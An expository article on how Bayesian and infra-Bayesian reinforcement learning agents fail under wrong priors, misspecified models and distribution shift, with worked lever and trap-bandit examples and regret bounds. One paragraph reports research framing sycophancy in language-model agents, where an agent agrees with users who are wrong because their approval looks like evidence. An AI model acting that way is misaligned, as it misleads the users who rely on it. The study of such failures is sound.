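# Wrong priors and spurious correlations in probabilistic reinforcement learning agents under distribution shift

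## How a Bayesian agent learns, and how its model can be wrong

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents, which are programs that choose actions, receive observations and rewards, and adjust their behaviour to collect more reward. A probabilistic agent's model is a list of candidate descriptions of its surroundings, each with a probability. The agent revises these probabilities as data come in and acts on the resulting predictions. This method has strong guarantees when the list contains the truth and the agent keeps facing the kind of situation it learned from, but both conditions often fail. The agent may start out nearly certain of something false, or have only false candidates to choose from. It may also rely on a pattern that held in its data by accident and later stops holding.

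### Environments, policies and Bayes' rule

Leike's thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) sets up the problem in a very general form. In each time step, the agent takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. The history is all the actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that turns any history into a probability distribution over the next action, and an environment is a rule that turns any history and action into a probability distribution over the next percept. The next percept can depend on the whole history, but in the simplest case it depends only on the latest action. The problem is then a multi-armed bandit, which is like a row of slot-machine levers, each with its own fixed probability of paying out.

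An agent can pull either of two levers, one steel and one brass. It knows that the steel lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. Its model includes two candidate environments, a generous one in which the brass lever gives the same reward with probability 0.9 and a stingy one in which that probability is 0.3. Before the first pull, the agent assigns a probability of 0.1 to the generous environment and 0.9 to the stingy one. These starting probabilities are its prior.

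Bayes' rule says how the probabilities should move. Write w(ν) for the prior probability of a candidate environment ν, and ν(h) for the likelihood, which is the probability that ν gives to the percepts in the history h. The posterior is then

w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(h) / Σ w(ν′) · ν′(h),

where the sum runs over all candidates ν′. If the agent pulls brass and it pays, the generous environment scores 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and the stingy one 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the generous environment rises from 0.1 to 0.25. A second payout in a row takes it to 0.5 and a third to 0.75. Each payout multiplies the odds by three, and each failure divides them by seven. The agent's own actions enter this calculation only as conditions. That it chose to pull brass is no evidence about how brass pays.

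### Two ways to act on a posterior

The standard Bayesian agent follows the policy with the highest expected reward, averaged over the candidate environments according to their probabilities. Before any pull, brass has an expected reward of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36 against 0.5 for steel, so an agent that maximises only the next reward pulls steel. Pulling steel gives it no information about brass, so it keeps pulling steel. An agent that plans over a thousand pulls tries brass a few times, because a one-in-ten chance of gaining an extra 0.4 on every later pull outweighs an expected loss of 0.14 on each of those trials. The Bayes-optimal policy therefore explores only as much as its prior implies is worthwhile.

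Thompson sampling is the main alternative. The agent draws one environment at random from the posterior, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. In the example, it pulls brass in about one period out of ten, even if it does not plan ahead. Those pulls supply the evidence that the short-sighted maximiser never collects.

Such rules can be compared by their regret, which is the reward an agent forfeits compared with always acting best in the true environment. If brass is in fact generous, each steel pull adds 0.4 to the regret, or 400 over a thousand pulls. Theorists count a class of problems as learnable when some algorithm keeps regret sublinear, meaning that the average regret per step falls towards zero. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves that Thompson sampling achieves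 this for any countable set of environments that contains the true one, under mild conditions on how the agent discounts future rewards. The proof also needs the stronger condition that the agent can recover from its mistakes, because otherwise a single experiment can lose it all future reward.

Both rules describe a purely probabilistic agent, meaning one that represents all its uncertainty with a single distribution. Adding a prior over environments, or a prior over priors, does not change this, because each averages into one combined environment. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this agent with one that can keep several models without assigning probabilities to them. The second agent applies a worst-case rule, choosing the action whose lowest expected reward over those models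 is highest. When the set contains only one model, this rule is the same as ordinary probabilistic evaluation.

### A wrong prior, a misspecified model, a wrong likelihood

Bayes' rule has three ingredients, and each can be at fault.

A wrong prior includes the true environment but gives it far too low a probability. For example, the agent with the levers has a wrong prior if brass is generous but the agent initially gave that a probability of one in a million.

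A model is misspecified when its list of candidates does not include the true environment. For example, Brass might pay on exactly every third pull, while every candidate gives it a fixed probability of paying. No amount of data can correct this through updating, because Bayes' rule multiplies a candidate's prior probability by its likelihood, so a candidate that starts at zero stays there. Some authors call a prior misspecified when it gives the truth too little weight, while the essay *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* uses the term for a prior that gives it none.

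A wrong likelihood is a mistake about how probable the data were under a candidate. Suppose a faulty counter records every payout of the brass lever twice, and the agent treats each record as a fresh pull. Three payouts should raise the odds for the generous environment from 1:9 to 3:1, but the agent counts six and raises them to 81:1. Strictly speaking, this is also a kind of misspecification, since no candidate describes the process that produced the records. The distinction is still useful because the agent can fix this error by correcting its account of how the data were produced, without a new hypothesis about the lever.

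*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* argues that misspecification is unavoidable for an agent in the open world, because the world contains the agent's own hardware and other agents that model it, and no agent can hold an exact description of something more complex than itself. A commenter under the essay objected that learning need not involve simulating the candidates. Suppose an unknown function returns either the size of the largest fully connected group in a network or the size of the largest group with no connections between its points. Both are infeasible to compute in general, but one query identifies the function: for a network of n points that are all connected, the first returns n and the second returns 1. The reply accepted the example but called such cases contrived, since it is very hard to imagine a list of candidates that is broad enough to hold an exact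 description of the universe, specifiable in practice and feasible to learn from. The reply seems right for open-ended settings, but for chess or a simulated maze the list can include the true rules. Leike's thesis avoids the difficulty in theory by letting the list include all computable environments, but no computer can run the resulting agent exactly.

### What holds when the truth is on the list

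David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the central positive result in 1962. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture with a full proof, states it for two probability distributions over infinite sequences of data. Let one be the true source of the data and the other the agent's belief. If every event that the agent considers impossible really has probability zero, then with probability one the largest gap between their probabilities for any future event, given the data so far, shrinks to zero. An agent with a countable list of possible environments meets this condition if it gives the true one any positive weight.

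The proof uses the ratio of the true probability of the data so far to the agent's probability for the same data. Under the agent's distribution, this ratio is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value, and such ratios converge. Once the ratio has settled, each new observation must be about equally probable under both distributions, so they make about the same predictions.

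A wrong prior costs a pure predictor surprisingly little. The standard measure here is the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler), which says how badly a distribution Q predicts data drawn from P:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) ).

The divergence between the true probabilities and the agent's predictions is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise. If the true environment has prior weight w, the total divergence over the agent's lifetime is at most ln(1/w), or 13.8 for a weight of one in a million. Leike's thesis gives a simpler bound for deterministic sequences. Each time the agent's most probable guess is wrong, it had given the right answer a probability of at most one half, so the probability it assigns to the whole sequence at least halves. That probability can never drop below w, so the agent makes at most log₂(1/w) mistakes, or nineteen for a weight of one in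 a million.

The theorem guarantees less for an agent that acts. The agent's policy and the environment together produce the data, so convergence holds only along the path the agent follows. Leike's thesis concludes that the agent learns the true value of its own policy but may never learn the value of actions it does not take. The short-sighted agent at the levers is an example. Its forecasts for steel are exactly right, but its probability that the brass lever is generous stays at 0.1 forever. If brass is generous, the agent loses 0.4 per pull, yet nothing contradicts its model in its data, which are all on-policy (produced by its own current way of acting).

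*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that the condition on impossible events is essentially necessary, as well as sufficient, for agreement about the whole infinite future. Next-step forecasts can become accurate under weaker conditions. QuantEcon simulated two observers of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. The observers' initial forecasts for heads were 0.11 and 0.89. Each observer's prior is spread over all possible biases and so gives probability zero to a long-run frequency of exactly 0.65, which means the theorem does not cover this case. But after 600 flips, 64% of them heads, both forecasts had come within about two percentage points of the truth, because the observed flips outweighed the priors.

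### What happens when no candidate is true

When a model is misspecified, the posterior still usually moves towards the candidate with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent considers only two probabilities of heads, 0.4 and 0.75. The KL divergence per flip is about 0.02 for the first and 0.14 for the second. After 50 heads and 50 tails, an agent that began with equal belief in both favours 0.4 by about 230,000 to 1. It is almost certain of a false value, though its forecast for each flip is off by only 0.1. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, proved a general version of this result for data with complicated dependencies. A candidate loses posterior weight exponentially, at a rate equal to the difference between its own divergence per step and the smallest divergence among the candidates.

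The result mainly assumes that each candidate's log-likelihood per step, measured against that of the true source, converges to a limit. Other assumptions concern how the prior fits the process that generates the data, and Shalizi notes that with a misspecified model his methods cannot guarantee convergence from conditions on the prior alone. Ties can also prevent convergence. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, mention a fair coin and an agent that allows only the biases 1/4 and 3/4, which are equally far from the truth. Each head multiplies the odds for 3/4 by three and each tail divides them by three, so the odds follow a random walk and never converge. After a hundred flips, a surplus of ten heads is not unusual, and it makes the agent favour 3/4 by 59,049 to 1. If tails later outnumber heads overall, the agent favours 1/4 instead.

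The failure can also be systematic. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* considers an agent that assumes coin flips are independent with an unknown bias, and that initially treats all biases as equally likely. Bayes' rule then reduces to Laplace's rule of succession, which says that after k heads in n flips, the probability of heads on the next flip is (k + 1)/(n + 2). If the flips in fact alternate strictly between heads and tails, the forecast tends to 1/2, which is the correct frequency but misses the pattern. The table below instead uses flips that come in blocks that double in length (1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on). Its last column compares two of the agent's candidate biases for heads, 2/3 and 1/3.

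| Flips so far | Heads | Tails | Forecast for the next flip | What follows | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | tails, 3/5 | 4 heads | 2 : 1 for 1/3 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | heads, 6/9 | 8 tails | 8 : 1 for 2/3 |
| 15 | 5 | 10 | tails, 11/17 | 16 heads | 32 : 1 for 1/3 |
| 31 | 21 | 10 | heads, 22/33 | 32 tails | 2,048 : 1 for 2/3 |
| 63 | 21 | 42 | tails, 43/65 | 64 heads | about 2.1 million : 1 for 1/3 |

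At the end of every block, the agent favours the side that is about to disappear, and it takes longer to switch each time. It goes on favouring heads for three flips during the eight tails, tails for five flips during the sixteen heads, and heads for eleven flips during the thirty-two tails. Meanwhile, it grows more confident. By flip 1,023, its posterior puts the probability of heads at 0.334, give or take 0.015, but the next 1,024 flips are all heads. Shalizi's theorem does not apply here, because the share of heads keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds and the log-likelihood per flip has no limit. A simple remedy would have been to include the rule "same as last time", which makes five mistakes in the first 63 flips, not counting the opening flip. The agent cannot learn this rule because every model it considers treats the flips as independent.

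An agent's actions determine which data it sees, and therefore which wrong model fits best. Esponda and Pouzo account for this by weighting the KL divergence by how often the agent visits each situation and takes each action there. A model's errors about an action the agent never takes therefore add nothing to the divergence, however large they are. If the agent changes its behaviour, the weights change and a different model may fit best, which may lead the agent to change its behaviour again.

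### Spurious correlations and distribution shift

A spurious correlation is a statistical link in the training data that does not reflect a cause and can break when conditions change. Suppose that in the hall where the agent learns, every brass lever that pays well has a long spring, which causes the high payout, and also happens to have a red handle. The handle's color predicts the payout perfectly, but repainting the handle would not change the payout.

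Bayes' rule does not protect the agent from a spurious correlation. Suppose one candidate explanation is that levers with red handles give a reward, and another is that levers with long springs do. If every lever in the hall has both features or neither, the two explanations assign the same probability to every outcome, so the ratio between their posterior probabilities never moves from the prior ratio. An agent that began by favouring handles four to one still does so after a million pulls. Only a lever with one feature but not the other can distinguish the two explanations. A spurious correlation is therefore more a condition in which the data fail to reveal the other three kinds of error than a fourth kind. The true explanation may have too little weight or be missing from the agent's candidates, and the agent's predictions look flawless either way.

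The flaw shows up under distribution shift, when the situations an agent acts in differ from those it learned from. They can differ in several ways.

The population of environments may change. For example, the agent may learn in a hall where nine in ten brass levers have low payouts and then play in one where nine in ten have high payouts, so a prior that was accurate in the first hall is wrong in the second. Alternatively, the inputs may change while the payouts stay the same. For example, new lighting may make the agent's camera images unlike any it has seen, so its forecasts now depend on how its model extrapolates beyond the data.

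A shift can also occur when nothing outside the agent changes. After a thousand pulls of the steel lever, the agent may switch to brass and enter a part of the world about which it has no data. Finally, the one choosing the actions may change. An agent can learn from the record of another player's pulls and then take over the lever itself. If that player heard a faint click before each payout and pulled only then, the record shows brass paying every time, and an agent that cannot hear the click will win less often than the record suggests. The click is a confounder, a factor that influences both the action and the outcome.

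### Learners without an explicit prior

Like Bayesian agents, most machine-learning systems fit statistical regularities in their data and must somehow select among explanations that fit equally well, although they do not apply Bayes' rule.

Under the minimum description length principle, a learner picks the single candidate P that minimises −log₂ P(x) + K(P), where x is the data and K(P) is a penalty for complexity. The first term measures fit, so when two candidates fit equally well, the learner picks the one with the smaller penalty, just as the prior decided between handles and springs. If K(P) is set to −log₂ w(P), where w(P) is the prior probability of P, the learner picks exactly the candidate with the highest posterior probability. Leike's thesis shows that when the candidates include the true one, such a learner converges along its own path as a Bayesian learner does. The thesis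 derives this guarantee from the same general theorem, which does not cover actions the learner never takes.

The link is looser for neural networks. A network trained by gradient descent, which adjusts its numerical weights step by step to reduce error, has no explicit list of candidates and no explicit penalty. Many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well, and the network's design, starting point and training procedure determine which one it reaches. These factors act like a prior in selecting among settings that fit equally well, but there is no posterior to inspect, and the theorems above do not automatically apply.

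*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) extends the analogy by describing language-model agents as learners with misspecified models, whose behaviour generates data that then confirm those models. One example is sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. If none of the models available to the agent separates a user's approval from being correct, the agent treats the approval it gets for agreeing as evidence that agreeing was correct. The paper borrows a theorem about Bayesian learners whose beliefs concentrate on the candidate models with the smallest KL divergence, weighted by the learner's own actions, and assumes that it applies to trained networks. Xu and colleagues report that experiments on six model families reproduced the patterns they predicted. This supports their description of the behaviour but doesn't show whether anything inside the networks resembles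 a posterior.

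## A bandit with a hidden trap: a prior that expects safety

A wrong prior does little harm to a pure predictor, because its total divergence from the truth can never exceed ln(1/w). An agent that acts on its predictions lacks this protection, because an outcome can be rare enough to barely change its forecasts yet harmful enough to determine which action is best. Aryal and colleagues built a small bandit problem around such an outcome to compare ordinary Bayesian agents with one that follows a worst-case rule.

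The bandit has two arms. One pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. Each run takes place in either a safe world or a risky one. In a risky world, the better-paying arm has a hidden trap and occasionally gives a reward of −1000. Safe worlds have no trap, and the worse-paying arm is harmless in both.

The written description of the experiment omits the chance of a catastrophe and the length of a run, but both can be calculated from the results. In a safe world, the worse arm has an expected reward 0.4 lower per pull, and the highest regret is 40, so a run has 100 pulls. In risky worlds, the highest regret is 960, or 9.6 per pull. The harmless arm has an expected reward of 0.3 per pull, so the arm with the trap must have one of −9.3. This equals 0.7 − 1000 × 0.01, so the chance of a catastrophe is 1% per pull.

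### A threshold at four percent

Let α be the probability that the agent currently gives to the world being risky. Once the agent knows which arm pays more often, its expected reward from that arm is 0.7 − 10α, since the trap takes away an average of 10 per pull in a risky world. The other arm is worth 0.3. Expected value therefore favours the better-paying arm whenever

0.7 − 10α > 0.3, that is, α < 0.04.

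The threshold stays at α = 0.04 even if the agent is unsure which arm is the better payer. If it thinks the first arm is the better payer with probability p, the first arm's expected reward exceeds the second's by (2p − 1)(0.4 − 10α). The uncertainty reduces the size of this difference through the factor 2p − 1, which doesn't depend on α.

In the main experiment, 99% of worlds were risky, and one Bayesian agent had a prior of 0.01 for a risky world. That agent values the better-paying arm at 0.6, twice as much as the other arm. An agent with the correct prior of 0.99 values the same arm at −9.2. A greedy agent, which maximises only the next expected reward, makes its first choice according to which side of the threshold its prior falls on. With a prior of 0.05, which is almost as far from the correct value as 0.01, it would begin as cautiously as with the correct prior.

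Given its prior, the agent makes a sensible bet. Over the 100 pulls of a safe run, the higher-reward arm earns 40 more than the lower-reward arm. In a risky run, the agent switches arms after the first catastrophe, so its average loss is limited to about 600. Weighted by their prior probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, these outcomes give the bet an expected value of about +33. Planning over the whole run would lead to the same choice, so only the prior is at fault.

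### Why the evidence comes too late

Bayes' rule eventually corrects the wrong prior in this bandit, as it should, but the order in which the evidence arrives causes problems.

Suppose the agent already knows which arm pays more often and keeps pulling it. That arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 in both kinds of world, so a payout is no evidence about the trap. In a risky world, catastrophes replace some of the zeros, so a zero has probability 0.29 there and 0.30 in a safe world. Each zero therefore multiplies the odds of a risky world by 29/30. Fifty pulls without a catastrophe will typically include about fifteen zeros, which cut those odds to 60% of what they were and lower the agent's α from 1% to about 0.6%. If the world is risky, this small change is in the wrong direction.

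An agent that started out expecting danger would be just as slow to be reassured by uneventful pulls. Lowering α from 0.99 to 0.04 takes about 230 zeros, which means more than 750 pulls of the suspect arm without an accident, and a run has only 100 pulls.

The first strong evidence of danger is the catastrophe. A reward of −1000 is impossible in a safe world, so a single one raises α to 1, and the agent switches permanently to the harmless arm. On average, it takes 100 pulls of the dangerous arm to get this reward, and the entire run is 100 pulls long.

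The agent still does well as a forecaster. It gives a catastrophe on the next pull a probability of 0.0001 when the true figure is 0.01, and the KL divergence between its forecast and the truth is only about 0.04 per pull. The total could not exceed ln 100, or about 4.6, even over an unlimited number of pulls. The divergence ignores the size of the reward, so an error of one percentage point in the probability of a reward of −1000 counts no more than the same error for a reward of 1.

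### Results in mostly risky worlds

With the prior of 0.01, the greedy Bayesian agent had a median regret of 609.6, and 65% of its runs included a catastrophe. With the correct prior of 0.99, the median regret was 9.6, and 4% of runs included a catastrophe. Each pull of the dangerous arm adds 9.6 to the regret, so these medians correspond to about 63 pulls and one pull. The 65% catastrophe rate is consistent with the 63% chance of at least one accident in 100 pulls at 1% each.

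The agent with the correct prior tries to find the arm that pays less, which would look perverse to someone who did not know about the trap. It picks its first arm at random. If that arm pays, the agent takes the payout as a sign of danger and switches to the other arm. If the arm pays nothing, the agent pulls it again. This usually works at once, but an unlucky string of zeros from the dangerous arm can keep the agent there. In the worst 5% of runs, it pulled the dangerous arm 15 or more times.

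With the wrong prior, Thompson sampling barely helped. Its median regret was 595.2 and its catastrophe rate was 64.5%. In the example of the steel and brass levers, it helped a short-sighted agent that never tried the brass lever. Here the agent needs to try the attractive arm less, and Thompson sampling avoids that arm mainly when it draws a risky world, which under this prior is about one draw in a hundred. With the correct prior, its median regret was somewhat higher than the greedy rule's (28.8 against 9.6), because it keeps drawing environments in which the dangerous arm is the harmless one until the evidence shows which arm is dangerous.

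### How the infra-Bayesian agent works

Aryal and colleagues test a remedy from infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020. The theory starts by distinguishing uncertainty that an agent has good grounds for describing with probabilities from uncertainty where it has no such grounds. The second kind is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. An infra-Bayesian agent averages over the first kind and prepares for the worst case under the second.

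The agent's belief is a set of evaluators. Each evaluator consists of a probability distribution over histories, a scale λ and an offset b, and it values a plan at

λ × (expected return under the distribution) + b.

At the outset λ is 1 and b is 0, so this is an ordinary expected return.

The agent can combine hypotheses into such a set in two ways. It can mix them with weights, as in any Bayesian prior, which gives a single averaged evaluator, or it can put them side by side without weights. In the trap bandit it does both. It averages over which arm gives more reward, with a probability of one half for each possibility, but it keeps the safe and risky worlds separate and assigns no probability to either. This gives it two evaluators, one for a safe world with unknown arms and one for a risky world with unknown arms.

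To choose an arm, the agent applies the worst-case rule to these two evaluators and breaks ties at random. Before the first pull, each arm is worth 0.5 under the safe evaluator and −4.5 under the risky one, so the first choice is random. Suppose the agent pulls the left arm and it pays. Under each evaluator, the probability that the left arm pays better rises from 0.5 to 0.7. The values are now as follows.

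| | Left arm | Right arm |
|---|---|---|
| Safe evaluator | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Risky evaluator | −6.42 | −2.58 |
| Lower of the two | −6.42 | −2.58 |

The agent moves to the right arm. Both of the lower values come from the risky evaluator and will continue to, so the agent acts exactly like a greedy Bayesian who is certain that the world is risky.

When an infra-Bayesian agent updates on an observation, it keeps a record of the return it expected in the cases the observation ruled out, which a Bayesian agent would discard. For example, if an evaluator assigned the actual observation a probability of 0.3, and the expected return in the other cases was 0.5, its scale after the observation is 0.3 and its offset is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. A future return of v then counts as 0.3v + 0.35. The agent then rescales the whole set so that a guaranteed return of 0 has a value of 0 and a guaranteed return of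 1 has a value of 1.

This bookkeeping keeps the agent's choices consistent over time. An agent that plans for the worst case and then discards the branches it has ruled out may abandon the plan it first judged best, because the worst case has changed. The offset prevents this by preserving the original comparison. The scale also lets the agent learn about hypotheses without assigning them probabilities. An evaluator that gave the data a very low probability ends up with a small scale, so the agent's next action has little effect on the value under that evaluator.

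If the set contains only one evaluator, the offset drops out when the agent rescales, and the rule becomes Bayes' rule. Aryal and colleagues checked this on four ordinary bandits, where their agent and a Bayesian agent with the same prior and random seeds produced identical regret curves. The method also takes little compute for problems of this size, because the update maps straight lines to straight lines and the agent therefore needs to store only the corners of its set.

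### The price of caution

The results for all the agents are below. "Prior" is the probability that the agent gave to a risky world before the first pull.

| Worlds | Agent | Prior | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% risky | Greedy Bayesian | 0.99 | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% risky | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
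| 99% risky | Thompson sampling | 0.99 | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% risky | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 99% safe | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 99% safe | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 99% safe | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent matched the greedy Bayesian agent with the correct prior, without needing a prior for danger. In mostly safe worlds, it pulled the worse arm 99 times out of 100, and its median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for the greedy agent.

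More time would not have helped the agent. The worse arm pays with probability 0.3 in both kinds of world, so pulling it produces no evidence that the world is safe. Because the agent avoids the other arm, it never collects the data that could make it less cautious. A similar problem arises with priors that experience never corrects and with pessimistic methods for learning from fixed data. In a safe world, the agent's regret therefore grows by 0.4 with every pull, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's regret remains linear.

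Taking the medians as typical, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution adds about 39 to its losses in a safe run of 100 pulls and saves about 600 in a risky one, so it helps on average if more than about 6% of worlds are risky. The caution is less worthwhile in longer runs. The Bayesian agent with the wrong prior loses an average of 960 in a risky world, however long the run, because it stops at the first catastrophe. The infra-Bayesian agent loses more than that in a safe world after 2,400 pulls.

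### The interval bandit and the choice of a prior

In their other bandit experiment on Knightian uncertainty, Aryal and colleagues removed the trap and made the odds unpredictable. Each of two arms pays 1 with a probability that an unknown process sets at every step. The agent knows only that this probability lies between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The process may be adversarial, so the agent can't use past payouts to predict the next one.

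The infra-Bayesian agent compares the arms' worst-case reward probabilities, 0.3 and 0.4, and always pulls the second arm. This guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Its regret is highest when the first arm is at 0.7 and the second at 0.4, a loss of 0.3 per step. An agent that always pulls the first arm can lose 0.5 per step, when the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent does not learn in this setting and is not meant to, because a hostile process could keep the first arm's rewards high for a long time to lure the agent.

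Each Bayesian agent in this comparison was certain of one corner of the permitted range. Only one corner favours the first arm, where that arm pays with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.4, and an agent certain of this corner pulls the first arm. But a prior that allows only a single point is extreme, and Aryal and colleagues concede that an agent with a uniform prior over the range would pick the second arm too, since the midpoints are 0.5 and 0.6. They argue that the limits alone do not determine which prior a Bayesian agent should adopt, so its behaviour rests on an extra assumption that the infra-Bayesian agent does not need.

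In the trap bandit too, an agent that had no idea whether the world was safe and set α to 0.5 would value the higher-reward arm at −4.3 and avoid it. Any agent whose prior was comfortably above 0.04 would also avoid it. The experiment shows that a worst-case rule beats a confident and badly wrong prior, but not that it beats the priors an uninformed Bayesian would be likely to choose.

The worst-case rule also depends on an assumption about which worlds belong in the set. Suppose the designer of the agent adds a third kind of world, in which the trap is in the worse-paying arm. Once the agent knows which arm pays more often, the worst case is 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 for that arm and 0.3 − 10 = −9.7 for the other, so the rule now selects the better-paying arm. In the risky worlds of the experiment, that arm has the trap, so adding another possible danger to the set makes the agent choose the trap.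 A Bayesian agent could have given the extra world a low probability, but this isn't possible under the worst-case rule as long as the worlds have no weights.

### A bound on the cost of a wrong prior

The general theory of wrong priors can sound more reassuring than the trap bandit. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (2021), prove that the performance of Thompson sampling degrades gracefully as its prior moves away from the truth. They compare two agents that both use Thompson sampling. One has as its prior the distribution P from which the environments really come, and the other has some different prior P′. The difference between their expected total rewards is at most

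2 · H² · TV(P, P′) · B.

H is the number of steps. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and P′ assign to the same event. B is the largest possible difference between the average rewards of the best and worst arms.

The H² factor comes from two effects, each proportional to H. At every step, the two agents may choose differently because their posteriors differ. Different choices bring in different data, which can drive the posteriors further apart. Simchowitz and colleagues show that, over the run, the probability that the two agents' histories differ is at most 2H times the distance between the priors. Once the histories differ, the agent with the wrong prior could lose up to B at each of the H steps.

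In the trap bandit, H is 100, B is 9.6 and the distance between a prior of 0.99 and one of 0.01 is 0.98, which gives a bound of about 188,000. No agent can lose more than H × B, or 960, in a run, so the bound rules out no possible loss. The size of the catastrophe matters little here, because the bound is informative only when the distance between the priors is below 1/(2H). For 100 steps that is 0.005, so the agent's prior would have to be between 0.985 and 0.995. At a distance of 0.98, the bound is uninformative even for a single pull.

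The theorem applies to rules for which a small change in the posterior makes only a small change in the action probabilities. Thompson sampling is one of these rules, but the greedy rule is not, because it jumps from one arm to the other as α crosses 0.04. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that no bound of this form can hold for every Bayesian rule. Their example is an algorithm that always pulls a certain arm if its prior gives that arm any chance of being best.

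They also prove that the bound can't be improved in general by more than a constant factor. But their proof uses problems with far more arms than steps, so an agent can't try most of the arms even once. The trap bandit has two arms and a hundred steps, and a sharper bound may well exist for problems like it. That bound would presumably have to depend on the prior at which the agent's decision changes, which total variation doesn't measure. For example, a prior of 0.05 is at a total variation distance of 0.94 from the truth, but a greedy agent with that prior loses almost no reward.

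Simchowitz and colleagues note that for very long runs, it is enough for the prior to give the truth some small positive probability, a condition theorists call a grain of truth. This holds in the trap bandit, where the expected loss stops growing at 960, so the average regret per step falls towards zero as the run gets longer. By that standard, the agent with the prior of 0.01 learns successfully, but the standard is of little use to an agent that has only 100 steps.

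Their remedy is to estimate the prior from earlier tasks. One experiment used a bandit with 20 arms, 10 pulls per task and 16 possible tasks, four of which came up 90% of the time. With the correct prior, Thompson sampling usually made its first pull on one of the arms that were best in the four common tasks, while with a wrong prior it spread its first pulls evenly over sixteen arms. An agent that explored for some tasks and then estimated the prior soon made its first pulls on the right four. For the more general priors they analyse, the number of exploratory tasks grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes four times as many. In the trap bandit, an agent that kept its records between runs would need far less precision, because it only has to find out whether more than 4% of worlds are risky. If 99% are, one or two runs would usually be enough. But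 the agent would still have to go through a catastrophe to learn this, and the method assumes that it gets another run.

### How much a worst-case agent can guarantee

Besides these experiments, the case for infra-Bayesian agents rests on guarantees that are supposed to hold even when no model in the agent's list describes the world completely. The essay *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* examines these guarantees and concludes that the general ones are so far "pretty weak", though better than the classical ones.

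The guarantees concern what the essay calls laws, which are partial descriptions of the world that fix some regularities and leave everything else to an imaginary opponent. For each law in its list, the agent must in the long run do about as well as the best policy would against the worst opponent that the law allows. This guarantee is weak because the world usually offers more reward than the worst opponent would, and the agent can miss out on the difference without breaking the guarantee. In the interval bandit, for example, the guaranteed reward is 0.4 per step. If the second arm gives 0.8, an agent could lose half of that reward and still meet the guarantee.

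The essay illustrates this with a hot stove. An agent has learned that touching the stove always burns it, and it expects the worst from everything its laws don't cover. Then the rain stops and it finds a coin. These events are better than any of its laws would predict in a hostile world, so the agent is already doing better than its guarantee, and the guarantee no longer rules out touching the stove again.

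A commenter replied that the agent would touch the stove only to explore, as any learner must, and that natural algorithms would not touch it without some plausible hypothesis on which doing so was beneficial. The essay's author answered that the agent in the story had finished exploring the stove, and that good weather should not cancel what it had learned. The commenter then looked for a stricter requirement that would rule out the behaviour. One proposal was that the agent should converge on a policy that remains best when a little noise is added to the true law. The commenter withdrew it after noticing that two laws can be true of the same world while no single policy is best for both. The first reply is a fair prediction about sensible algorithms, but on that account the good behaviour would come from the algorithm and not from the theorem.

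A richer list of laws narrows the gap. The essay describes an environment that shows one symbol at every position divisible by a square number larger than 1, and another symbol at all other positions. A classical agent whose hypotheses all have finitely many states cannot represent this sequence, so its guarantee doesn't rule out absurd behaviour when it sees the sequence. An infra-Bayesian agent can hold the law that every position divisible by 4 or 9 shows the first symbol, without specifying the other positions. This law covers enough of the pattern to rule out the absurd behaviour for an agent with low regret. It is an open question how detailed the laws would have to be to do this for the real world.

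When the essay appeared, Kosoy had not yet published her bounds on how fast such agents learn. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, supplied them for bandits in which each arm has a set of possible distributions, and Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extended the theory to a much wider class of problems. They define regret against a model M over T rounds as the largest value, over all environments consistent with M, of

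T · v(M) − (expected total reward),

where v(M) is the highest expected reward per round that the agent could secure in the worst case if it knew M. For two families of problems, one of bandits and one of reinforcement learning in separate episodes, they prove that regret grows roughly as √T, so the average shortfall per round goes to zero.

The algorithm works like a prediction market. Each model has a bettor who profits if the model is true and the market's forecasts conflict with it. Another, pessimistic bettor profits whenever the market overestimates the coming reward. The algorithm sets the forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No bettor can then profit forever, so the forecasts cannot stay wrong or over-optimistic for long. A second procedure picks actions that either are forecast to earn high rewards or help to tell the models apart.

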